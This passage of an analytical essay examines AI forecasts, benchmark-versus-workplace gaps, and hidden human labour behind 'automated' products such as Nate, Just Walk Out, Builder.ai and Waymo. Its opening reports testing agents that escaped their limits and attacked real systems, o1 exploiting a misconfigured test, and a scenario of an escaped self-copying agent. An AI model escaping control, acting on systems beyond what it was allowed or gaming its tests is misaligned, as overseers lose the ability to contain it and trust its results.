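These cases don't fit easily into the four degrees of autonomy, which describe an arrangement between people and a machine. The testers had intended the agents to work unattended within limits, but the limits failed. The agents acted without supervision on real systems for a few days, and OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack had ended. The agents were more capable than many forecasters expected for 2026, but the incident should not count as confirming forecasts of deployment, since nobody wanted the work done.

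None of the forecasts in the table mentioned such behaviour, though Gartner listed poor control of risks as a reason for cancelling projects. Amodei came closest when he warned, in the talk where he made his forecast about code, that nobody can be sure what a model will do before large numbers of people use it. He had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which described how a system might exploit flaws in the way people score it. In 2024, before any of these forecasts, OpenAI had reported that its o1 model got round a broken hacking exercise by using a badly configured part of the test system.

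*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, was more explicit. It included an agent that might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped from its developer. People had therefore foreseen this kind of behaviour, but the dated forecasts didn't estimate how often it would happen or how much it would delay everything else.

An accident may hold back a particular product much more than it holds back research. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it placed new restrictions on Astra because of the model's possible hacking skills, and the computing power used for training and experiments on models of that class fell by a further 59% in a week. But researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Cruise, by contrast, had only one product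 to sell and never recovered from its accident.

### Why agents do better on tests than at work

AI test scores in 2026 rose faster than almost every measure of economic results. Hong and colleagues blame some of the gap on the tests. Designers often choose tasks that are hard for current AI without checking how well people do them, and they prefer tasks that are easy to mark. Developers also sometimes train models for a particular test. All three practices make models look more ready for a job than they are.

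The rest of the gap comes from the workplace. In a study that MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed to release a program, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, which corresponds to 180% more code in the same time, the total falls to:

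0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 = 0.77 of the original time

A team could then make 1 ÷ 0.77 = 1.3 times as many releases, an increase of 30%. Even if the writing took no time, releases would rise by only 56%. The 36% is an assumption chosen to match the result, and the 180% is the top of a range, so this calculation shows how the effect could arise but doesn't prove that it did. More code might also take longer to review, which would make the gain smaller. OpenAI expects the same effect in its own laboratory, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and limit progress.

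The missing downloads need another explanation. Users have limited time and attention, and a program nobody needed before is still unnecessary when it becomes easy to write. Some new releases may also be poor. The developer Armin Ronacher gave GPT-6 Astra a weekend to build a new version of the programming language Python and let it organise the work itself. It started helpers and kept its own notes, but he concluded that he didn't know how to use it for real software engineering. This is only one case, and other programmers report much better experiences.

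Amodei's forecast about code concerned the stage of software work that was easiest to measure and quickest to automate, and at Anthropic it was nearly right within about a year. It would have been much less accurate if read as a forecast of how much more software people would get or how few programmers they would need.

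## Signs that a system works without people

A figure such as "90% of the code" measures a machine's output but not the work people still do around it. Determining whether a product runs by itself requires looking for those people. They can be hard to see from outside, because a refund or a taxi ride looks much the same to the customer whether or not someone in an office helped.

A good first step is to follow one ordinary case from arrival until its result is final, and list everyone who might be involved: whoever sets it up, approves a step, resolves what the software flags as uncertain, checks the result afterwards or handles the complaint. The list usually shows the product's degree of autonomy. Seven kinds of evidence then show how much work those people do and how well the system works without them.

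| Sign | What to ask for | A good answer | How a seller can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per unit of work | Everyone who works on cases, including contractors, and the number of cases | Cases grow much faster than staff | Leave out contractors, or call reviewers "trainers" |
| Interventions per task or mile | A count of all instructions, approvals, corrections and takeovers | A low rate, even on the worst day | Count only takeovers, or divide by a very small unit |
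| Share of cases handed to a person | Cases handed over or checked, out of all that arrived | A small share, with few errors in the rest | Let doubtful cases through |
| Who pays when it fails | The contract | The seller pays, and the customer has no duty to check | Cap the payment, or require the customer to review everything |
| Use after the trial ends | Customers still paying a year or more later, and what their staff now do | Most stayed, and moved staff to other work | Count trials and idle licences as customers |
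| Performance on unselected cases | Results for every case in a period that the checker picks | Results close to those in the demonstration | Call the failures "edge cases" |
| Checks by outsiders | The full report, who paid for it and what data they saw | The outsiders chose the sample and published the results | Commission an audit of an easier question |

It is best to ask for several of these figures for the same period, because a seller can often improve one by making another worse.

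### A service that is "92% automated"

Suppose a large online retailer that gets 1,000 refund requests a day uses a later version of Pennant, the invented refund program. Pennant sends 80 of the requests to clerks and decides the other 920 itself. The clerks check 20% of those decisions afterwards. Pennant's maker advertises the service as "92% automated".

Before the retailer bought Pennant, its clerks spent an average of 6 minutes on each request, or 100 hours a day in total. The 80 requests that Pennant now hands over are the difficult ones, which still take 15 minutes each. Checking a decision takes 3 minutes. Suppose also that 5% of Pennant's decisions are wrong, a clerk who finds a mistake needs 10 minutes to correct it, and each mistake that no one finds leads to a complaint that takes 20 minutes to resolve.

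| Work left for people | Cases a day | Minutes each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult requests | 80 | 15 | 20.0 |
| Checks | 184 | 3 | 9.2 |
| Corrections after checks | 9.2 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Complaints | 36.8 | 20 | 12.3 |
| Total | | | 43.0 |

People still do 43% of the original work, although the advertisement implies 8%. That is still a large saving, because the retailer needs about six clerks instead of 14 if each works seven hours a day. The advertised figure is misleading because it counts cases rather than time, and the cases left for people take longer than average. It also leaves out checks and complaints. If those are included, people deal with about 300 of the 1,000 requests.

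The maker could raise the headline figure to 96% by having Pennant hand over only the 40 hardest requests. If Pennant got half of the extra 40 it handled wrong, the clerks' hours would fall slightly, to about 39. A buyer who asked only about automation and staffing would think the service had improved, even though the number of customers who received a wrong decision would rise from 46 a day to 66.

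The timing of the checks matters too. If clerks read all 920 decisions before the retailer sent them, Pennant would be an advisory system and people would work a combined total of about 74 hours a day. The maker could still say that the program decided 92% of the requests.

### Products with people behind them

Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase at any online shop after a single tap. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The office's statement, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, alleges that he told investors the app worked without human intervention except in certain "edge cases", and that its actual automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre allegedly completed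 the purchases by hand. According to the indictment, Saniger also had engineers build simple bots in late 2021 to handle some transactions, so the zero presumably covers only the AI he had advertised.

These are allegations, and the law presumes Saniger innocent unless prosecutors prove them. If they are true, the company tracked the most useful figure, its automation rate, on an "automation rate dashboard", but Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret. He raised more than $40 million. An investor who had asked for the contractors' invoices, or for every purchase made in a given week, could have found the problem without understanding the software. *Nate App Founder Charged With Fraud for Faking AI Use* (Gánem, 2025) mentions a 2022 investigation that found people in the Philippines and Romania doing the work. It cites the prosecutors' press release for this, but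 the release doesn't mention the investigation.

The evidence about Amazon's Just Walk Out is less clear. The system uses cameras to identify what customers take, so they can leave a shop without stopping at a till. Retail Insight Network quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site, that in mid-May 2022 the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales. Amazon's internal target was reportedly 20 to 50, so the rate was 14 to 35 times the target. Amazon disputed the number. In Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon hits back at media reports that its Just Walk Out technology*, the company says it is "erroneous" to report that people watched shoppers from afar, and describes the work as labelling data to improve the software. But Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon’s checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review* quotes a statement that staff may also validate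 "a small minority of shopping visits" when the software's result is uncertain.

Both accounts could be accurate. The disputed figure dates from 2022, and the system may have improved before Amazon replied. The figure of 700 reviews per 1,000 sales also doesn't necessarily mean people reviewed 70% of sales, because one large basket might need several reviews. The purpose of each review matters most, because someone who decides whether a shopper took one yoghurt or two before the bill goes out is doing a cashier's job, while someone who labels an old video to train the software is not. Shoppers couldn't tell which kind of review was happening, because the receipt arrived by email after they had left.

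Del Rey (2024) reports in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* that Amazon said in April 2024 it was removing the system from its American grocery stores. Retail Insight Network blames the removal on the cost of labelling. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* reports Amazon's explanation that people buying many groceries want to see the total as they shop, and adds that Amazon continued to license the system to other retailers. The system's record after the trial stage is therefore mixed, and its removal doesn't settle the argument about reviewers.

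Builder.ai shows that critics can exaggerate too. The London company sold an app-building service with an AI assistant called Natasha, and went bankrupt in 2025. Reports such as International Business Times' *AI Startup Backed by Microsoft Revealed to Be 700 Indian Employees* then claimed that Natasha was really hundreds of engineers in India pretending to be a chatbot. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for programmers, repeated the claim, but after interviewing former employees it published a correction titled *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*.

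Nobody seriously disputes that Builder.ai relied on a lot of human labour. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #137* (2025) reports that the company had 300 engineers of its own and used another 500 to 1,000 through outsourcing firms in several countries, which is probably where the number 700 came from. It sold this outside network alongside Natasha. In 2024 it was working on more than 500 client apps, or roughly one or two outsourced developers per app. No court has ruled on the claim that people pretended to be a machine, and former employees have reasons to defend their work. But whether or not the claim is true, the headcount shows that Natasha wasn't building apps without people.

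### Waymo's remote staff

Waymo is harder to judge because its cars drive themselves but also get help from people. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of driverless vehicles how many times remote staff helped per mile or per trip, and how often their input changed what a vehicle was going to do. Those are the right questions for measuring interventions, but none of the seven companies answered them, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's office.

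The companies gave different reasons. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the truck developer Aurora replied only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued that the figures could mislead because companies count differently. That is true, but a common definition could solve the problem. In its letter, Waymo called the data a trade secret and added that the raw number of requests wasn't important because the cars resolve the vast majority before an agent replies. Waymo could still have published the number that agents answered.

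Saniger allegedly told people at Nate that its data was a trade secret too, so a refusal doesn't distinguish an honest company from a dishonest one. Staffing figures are more useful. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time for 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. The cars drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. A human driver averaging 20 mph would need 200,000 hours to cover four million miles, so the agents' working time is about 6% of a driver's. They spend even less time helping if they sometimes wait for requests.

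The figures come from Waymo, but they would have to be far off for people to be secretly driving the cars. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reported that the fleet relies on "just 70 people", but that is the number on duty at one time. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 300 employees working 40 hours a week.

Waymo's agents do jobs such as checking whether a car is clean and suggesting a path around an obstacle, and the car's software can reject their suggestions. A specialist team in the United States can also move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, though Waymo said it had never used this tool outside training. Tesla's staff have more control and can, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. A count of interventions should list such takeovers separately from advice.

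An agent's advice can still change what a car does. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation that found a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after an agent gave the car incorrect information. The software therefore doesn't catch every mistake, though one incident doesn't show how often this happens. Average staffing is also a poor guide to the staff needed on bad days, such as during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when requests overwhelmed the staff.

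Whether to count other employees depends on the claim. Jalopnik put the staff of each Waymo depot at about 70. *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) includes an interview with one of these workers about what passengers leave in the cars. If each of the 14 cities that Jalopnik counted had only one such depot, the depots would employ nearly 1,000 people, over three times the number of remote agents. These workers don't make the driving less autonomous, but they matter to an investor who has heard that the business needs hardly any people.

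### How much freedom users give agents

Users of software agents often decide how closely to supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions to see what users chose. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions.

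The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops.) Beginners had less need to interrupt because they had usually approved each step already. A seller could therefore advertise a 5% interruption rate as a sign of autonomy, even though it came from the users who supervised most closely.

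Interventions can also look rare when they are counted per turn instead of per session. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical session has about four turns. If interruptions happened at random, a rate of 9% per turn would mean at least one interruption in 31% of four-turn sessions. Counting interruptions also leaves out most of the user's involvement, since every turn begins with an instruction.

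Turn length is also easy to misuse, because a longer turn might mean that the agent was doing harder work, but it could also mean that the model was slow. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Anthropic also looked at agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of their actions. That figure could be too high, because Claude made the classifications and sometimes detected a person who wasn't there, or too low, because Anthropic couldn't see any checks that customers made later. Human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%). One likely reason is that people don't want to approve hundreds of separate steps. As a result, supervision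 may be lightest on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to find.

Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. The success rate on its employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is reasonable evidence that the supervised system needed less help than before. But Anthropic sells Claude Code, its employees probably know the product unusually well, and Claude classified which tasks had succeeded.

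Success rates depend heavily on the standard of proof. In the later study, which covered about 400,000 sessions, users with at least intermediate knowledge of their task achieved at least partial success in 91% to 92% of sessions, by Claude's judgement. When Anthropic required full success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, the figure was 28% to 33%, though some of the other sessions may have succeeded without leaving such evidence. Users also made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, so even those who left nearly all the coding to Claude were directing the work.

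### What outside checks cover

An outside audit can be thorough without showing how often a system needs human help. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and spent several days at one of its sites. By Waymo's account, the auditors confirmed that the company followed the industry's published best practice and that its remote agents assisted the cars but did not drive them. But the industry wrote that standard itself, and Aurora says it led the work. Waymo's description of the audit does not include how often the cars need help.

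*Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers. The human drivers included drunk and reckless ones, so the advantage over a careful driver is probably smaller. The institute studied only Waymo because no other company had released the data it needed. The result is good evidence about safety, but it doesn't show how much the cars depend on people, because a car could achieve the same record with frequent remote help or with none.

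### Early and late signs

Some signs are available before anyone buys the product. A contract clause that requires staff to review every decision suggests that the seller doesn't trust the product to work alone. An offer to pay for mistakes is more encouraging, provided the seller has enough money to honor it. Investors can also ask about the seller's use of contractors. The seller's definition of an intervention should be available too, even if the number of interventions isn't.

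A trial can show how many cases the system hands over to people, how long they spend on them, and how it performs on work the seller didn't choose, but the customer has to pick the period and keep every case in the results. The Pentagon's land vehicle did much better on routes chosen for it than it would have on unknown ground, and a refund program will also do better if the seller removes the awkward requests first. A trial should also include a busy period, since the average day is a poor guide to how many people the system needs on its worst day.

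Other evidence takes years to collect. A buyer in 1987 couldn't have known that most of the expert systems in Gill's survey would fall out of use within five years. Rare failures show up only in a large fleet or after a long wait. Staffing per case becomes convincing only when the number of cases has grown a lot and the number of people hasn't. Someone judging a product in its first year therefore has to rely mostly on contracts, headcounts and a well-run trial, none of which shows whether customers will still be using it in five years.

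## What collections of forecasts show, and how to use them on a new one

When a forecast is about a system that nobody has built, there are no contracts, headcounts or trial results to check it against. A reader can still look at how similar forecasts turned out, but their measured accuracy depends heavily on who collected them.

### Collecting forecasts fairly

Most collections start from quotations that people remember, and people remember bold ones. Histories of AI repeat Simon's line about "any work that a man can do". Few mention the researchers who told *Life* in 1970 that 15 years was more realistic than the three to eight it attributed to Minsky. (They were wrong too.)

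A fairer method is to choose a rule before looking at any outcomes, such as collecting every prediction of when driverless taxis would arrive that appeared in two named trade magazines between 2012 and 2017. The collector then keeps everything that fits the rule, including predictions of distant dates and claims that driverless taxis would never arrive. The collector should also note who made each forecast, because five predictions by Ray Kurzweil are not five independent opinions. Separating volunteered statements from survey answers also helps, because surveys reach people who would not have offered a forecast unprompted.

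Suppose nine researchers privately expect a certain machine to arrive in 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 70 and 100 years. Their median is 30 years. If only those who expect it within 20 years announce their forecasts, the public record contains four forecasts with a median of 12.5 years. If the machine then arrives after exactly 30 years, someone who checks the record after 20 years will find that all four forecasts were wrong, and the record won't include the researcher who correctly expected 30 years.

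Even if all nine had made forecasts, the four shortest would have come due first. Early scores therefore make the group as a whole look worse than it may be, because until the event happens, every forecast that has come due is a miss, however sensible the others are.

AI Impacts, a group that studies predictions about AI, has tried to estimate the size of these effects. Its *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) suggests that using volunteered statements instead of surveys makes the median date too early by less than a decade, and that using groups selected for optimism, such as people who chose to work on the problem, makes it too early by around two decades. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, and they apply to forecasts that look decades ahead, so they should not be used to adjust short-range forecasts.

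### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The best-known collection covers predictions from 1950 onwards. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 statements that two researchers had found in a systematic literature search. Of these, 95 gave a date by which a machine would have roughly human mental abilities.

Armstrong converted each forecast to a single year so he could compare them. He used the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or a group's median answer. If someone had predicted only a weaker or a much stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

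The experts often disagreed by fifty years. The most common wait was 16 to 25 years, which 34 of the 95 predictions gave. Fifteen predictions had failed by 2012, and their waiting times had clustered in much the same way. One explanation is that predicting AI in about 20 years makes a forecaster's work seem important, with little risk that anyone will prove the forecast wrong before they retire. Armstrong and Sotala also tested another theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

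The paper's most striking claim, that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction, and taken the label "expert authority" to mean that the person was an expert. As a result, Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups, and Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the error and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

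Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, into four groups:

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were very sparse, but the groups do seem to differ in the way selection bias would produce. The people who had chosen to work on general AI were the most likely to expect it within 25 years.

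AI Impacts had already doubted the comparison with non-experts in 2015, and drew a milder conclusion from the collection. Many individual predictions must be wrong by decades, because they contradict each other by that much, but AI Impacts concluded that the group as a whole, while less reliable than many other kinds of prediction, could be "still potentially fairly informative". Some of the disagreement arises because people are dating different events. Pei Wang, one of the researchers AI Impacts quotes, took human-level AI to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a person, while Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when machines could do about 80% of human jobs.

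The database can't test that conclusion. Until people agree that human-level AI exists, nobody can check whether the middle of the distribution was close.

Armstrong and Sotala had other reasons for doubt, which the spreadsheet error doesn't affect. Specialists judge best when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, according to research on expertise, but people who predict human-level AI get almost no such feedback. They also distinguish progress by "grind", which takes money and steady work, from progress that needs a new insight. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, at least on projects they aren't working on themselves. Mathematicians, by contrast, seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem.

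### What experts said when someone asked them

In 2016 Katja Grace surveyed leading AI researchers, and the 352 who replied gave dates for 32 milestones, such as folding laundry as well as the best humans or writing a high-school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander (2023) compared their median dates with what had happened. Six milestones had come sooner than the experts expected, and six had come later or were overdue. The history essay arrived in 2023, exactly as forecast. The experts were wrong about only one thing they had been 90% sure of, that a program would have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds.

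This count is weaker evidence of excellent calibration than it seems. By the dates in Alexander's table, three milestones came up to a year late and another five were overdue, so eight were late instead of six. A later table in the same article marks two of the early milestones as not yet achieved. All six early milestones were forecast for 2026. In June 2023, a milestone with that date could count as early but not yet as late, and nine others with that date were still open.

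Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same questions and mostly new respondents. This time nine milestones came sooner than the median forecast and none came later. None could have been late yet, because the earliest date the experts gave for any milestone was 2024, after Alexander did his count. The nine early ones are harder to dismiss, because the experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Three had happened before the survey began, including a program's victory over top poker players in 2019, which the experts expected in 2027. Alexander's judges ruled that ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey ended, when the experts had expected them to take four to ten years.

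The second survey makes the success of the first look partly like luck. Alexander suspects that many respondents had no real model of when machines would be able to do a task, and chose a number based on how hard it sounded. Someone who always answers "in six years" will look accurate if the event comes six years after the first answer, but will be far off if asked again just before it happens. The data partly support this idea. Between the two surveys, the median milestone's date moved three years later, halfway between no change, which would mean the experts had kept their dates, and six years, which would mean they had repeated the same waiting time.

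Wording also made a large difference. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2061. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2138, even though occupations consist of tasks.

A more recent panel has also underestimated how fast AI capability would grow. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reported that recent test scores suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Its *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) found that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. Even so, the median expert expected artificial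 general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. To meet the survey's standard, AI would have to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' underestimation of test scores doesn't prove that 2050 is too late, because a system can do well on tests and still be far from meeting that standard.

### Forecasters who keep their own score

Surveys usually keep respondents anonymous, so they don't have to account for wrong answers. A few forecasters have published their predictions and assessed them in public. On 1 January 2018, Brooks made dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel. He has reviewed them every January since and promises to continue until 2050. In his eighth review, in 2026, he judged that they had held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall. He had expected people to be using a conversational program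 with a long-term grasp of context by 2025, but didn't think one existed. He had also predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from research already in print. Language models fit that description, though he admits he had no idea it would be them.

In many of his predictions, Brooks says that something will happen *no earlier than* a given year. These were bold in 2018, because they contradicted what most of the industry was promising. But they can fail only if the event happens before that year, so "no earlier than 2028" is correct whether the event happens in 2029, in 2090 or never.

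His less formal judgements from January 2026 have done worse. He wrote that only Waymo and Zoox would decide whether driverless cars succeeded in America, and that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". He thought Tesla's car without a steering wheel was years from any realistic deployment, but it began carrying paying passengers in Austin later that year.

The annual State of AI Report ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones, but it depends on how easy the predictions were. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that expected artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates one of the essay's major predictions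 as wrong, two as open, two as too early to judge and three as on track, though these three can't be counted as hits yet.

The most detailed grading is of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and finds that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the same progress takes about 1.5 times as long as predicted (1 ÷ 0.65), so the lateness ratio is about 1.5.

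The 65% depends on several choices. The group first averaged the results within each category, such as revenue or computing power, so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, wouldn't dominate. This gave figures between 58% and 66%. Treating all 15 predictions equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%.

Scoring a single prediction can be just as debatable. *AI 2027* predicted that agents would improve from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best score by then was 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) instead compared the forecast with a score of 82% from late September and called the result "remarkably close". The forecast was nearly right about the level of the score, given a little extra time, but the improvement by the deadline was only about a fifth of what the scenario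 predicted.

The scenario also did badly on how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. Second Thoughts quotes someone involved in the grading as saying this was mostly because the group had revised its estimate of the starting level, not because progress had been so slow.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the overall pace to between 70% and 90%, or a lateness ratio of 1.1 to 1.4. A pace below 100% is roughly what the scenario's writers should have expected. One of them suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies that this writer thought events would probably move more slowly.

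### Errors about capability and errors about deployment

A survey of 421 people at the start of 2025 allows a direct comparison between forecasts of test scores and forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

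| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
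| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the tests, apart from one large error on Cybench. They did much worse on revenue and public concern. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the true figure would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

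People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate over one year as those who expected them later. One-year accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whose long-term view is right.

Forecasts of AI revenue have been both too high and too low. International Resource Development's 1983 forecast was about nine times too high, while the forecasters of 2025 guessed about half the true figure. Neither forecast was about autonomy, and forecasts of unattended work, such as those for driverless cars, have mostly been too early.

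The direction of the error also seems to depend on who made the forecast. The dates that company executives volunteered for their own products were mostly too early. Since 2022, the dates that experts gave in surveys have mostly been too late, at least for what systems could do in tests. Adjusting the experts' forecasts to correct for the executives' errors would therefore make them worse.

### Four ways to use the record

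Brooks discounts new forecasts because earlier ones predicted things too soon. He argues that research, hype, large-scale deployment and changes to the whole economy move at very different speeds, and that people wrongly expect the speeds to match. He now applies this to humanoid robots, which one company's chief executive expects in 10% of American homes by 2030. The approach works best on promises of deployment by people with something to sell, such as the carmakers' dates for driverless cars. But it doesn't help predict early arrivals, which both the respondents to the 2022 survey and Brooks himself, on Tesla, failed to foresee.

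The AI Futures Project relies more on measured trends, especially METR's *time horizons*. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs each AI model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

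METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both released by Anthropic in 2025. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later put the doubling time at about four months.

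The argument for using such trends is that outsiders measure them over several years, so a forecaster doesn't have to trust anyone's promises. The AI Futures Project writes down a detailed path, later measures how fast events are following it, and stretches or shrinks the rest of the timeline to match. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to far surpassing people during 2027. At 65% of the forecast pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

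A trend can continue only while steady effort, which Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", is enough, and nobody knows whether automating research also needs a new insight. The trend is also getting harder to measure. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, but called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. People can also disagree about what a trend predicted. On a stricter version of the measure, which requires 80% success, progress in 2025 ran at 1.04 times the pace of the AI Futures Project's central path but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project had published. The two figures differ because the published curve contained an error.

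The resulting dates have moved so much within a year that any one of them needs a wide margin. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November 2026 the group published another update, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

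The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI capabilities to advance faster than organisations adopt them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations take decades to change how they work around a general-purpose technology, and are especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Many past cases fit this view, including MYCIN, which never entered routine care, and the programmers whose code output grew much faster than their releases. But the revenue of the three AI companies in Epoch AI's survey grew almost fivefold in 2025, which is evidence against slow adoption. The argument is also weakest for AI research, because a laboratory that automates its own work doesn't have to wait for other industries to change.

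Others consider the record too thin to support any correction. Armstrong and Sotala came close to this view, recommending "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any date for AI. Few forecasts have reached their target dates, and those that have are not independent. Twenty executives who were wrong about driverless cars for the same reasons are closer to one observation than to 20. The 2016 and 2022 surveys give opposite impressions of how good experts are. Even on the forecasting website Metaculus, where users compete for accuracy, the predicted date for a fairly modest kind of general AI moved from 2055 to 2033 after the release of one language model, then back to a later date, and then sharply earlier in 2022.

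Alexander, who reports these swings, still thinks the forecasts are worth using. On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened, though by less on AI (0.88 points) than on all subjects (1.25). He also worries that people who give up on forecasts will say nobody knows AI is coming soon and then assume it must be far off, or make the opposite mistake.

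This last warning also applies to people who discount forecasts and people who extrapolate trends. It is safest to use the record narrowly, applying test-score trends to next year's test scores and executives' past delays to an executive's new promise. Many forecasts fall between these cases and need both kinds of evidence.

### A worked example: an automated AI researcher by March 2028

A reader has to restate OpenAI's target of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 in specific terms before checking it. The task is AI research, the setting is presumably OpenAI's own laboratory, and the scale is at least one system. "Automated" suggests unattended work within limits, but OpenAI has not specified how much help people may give or how likely it is to meet the target.

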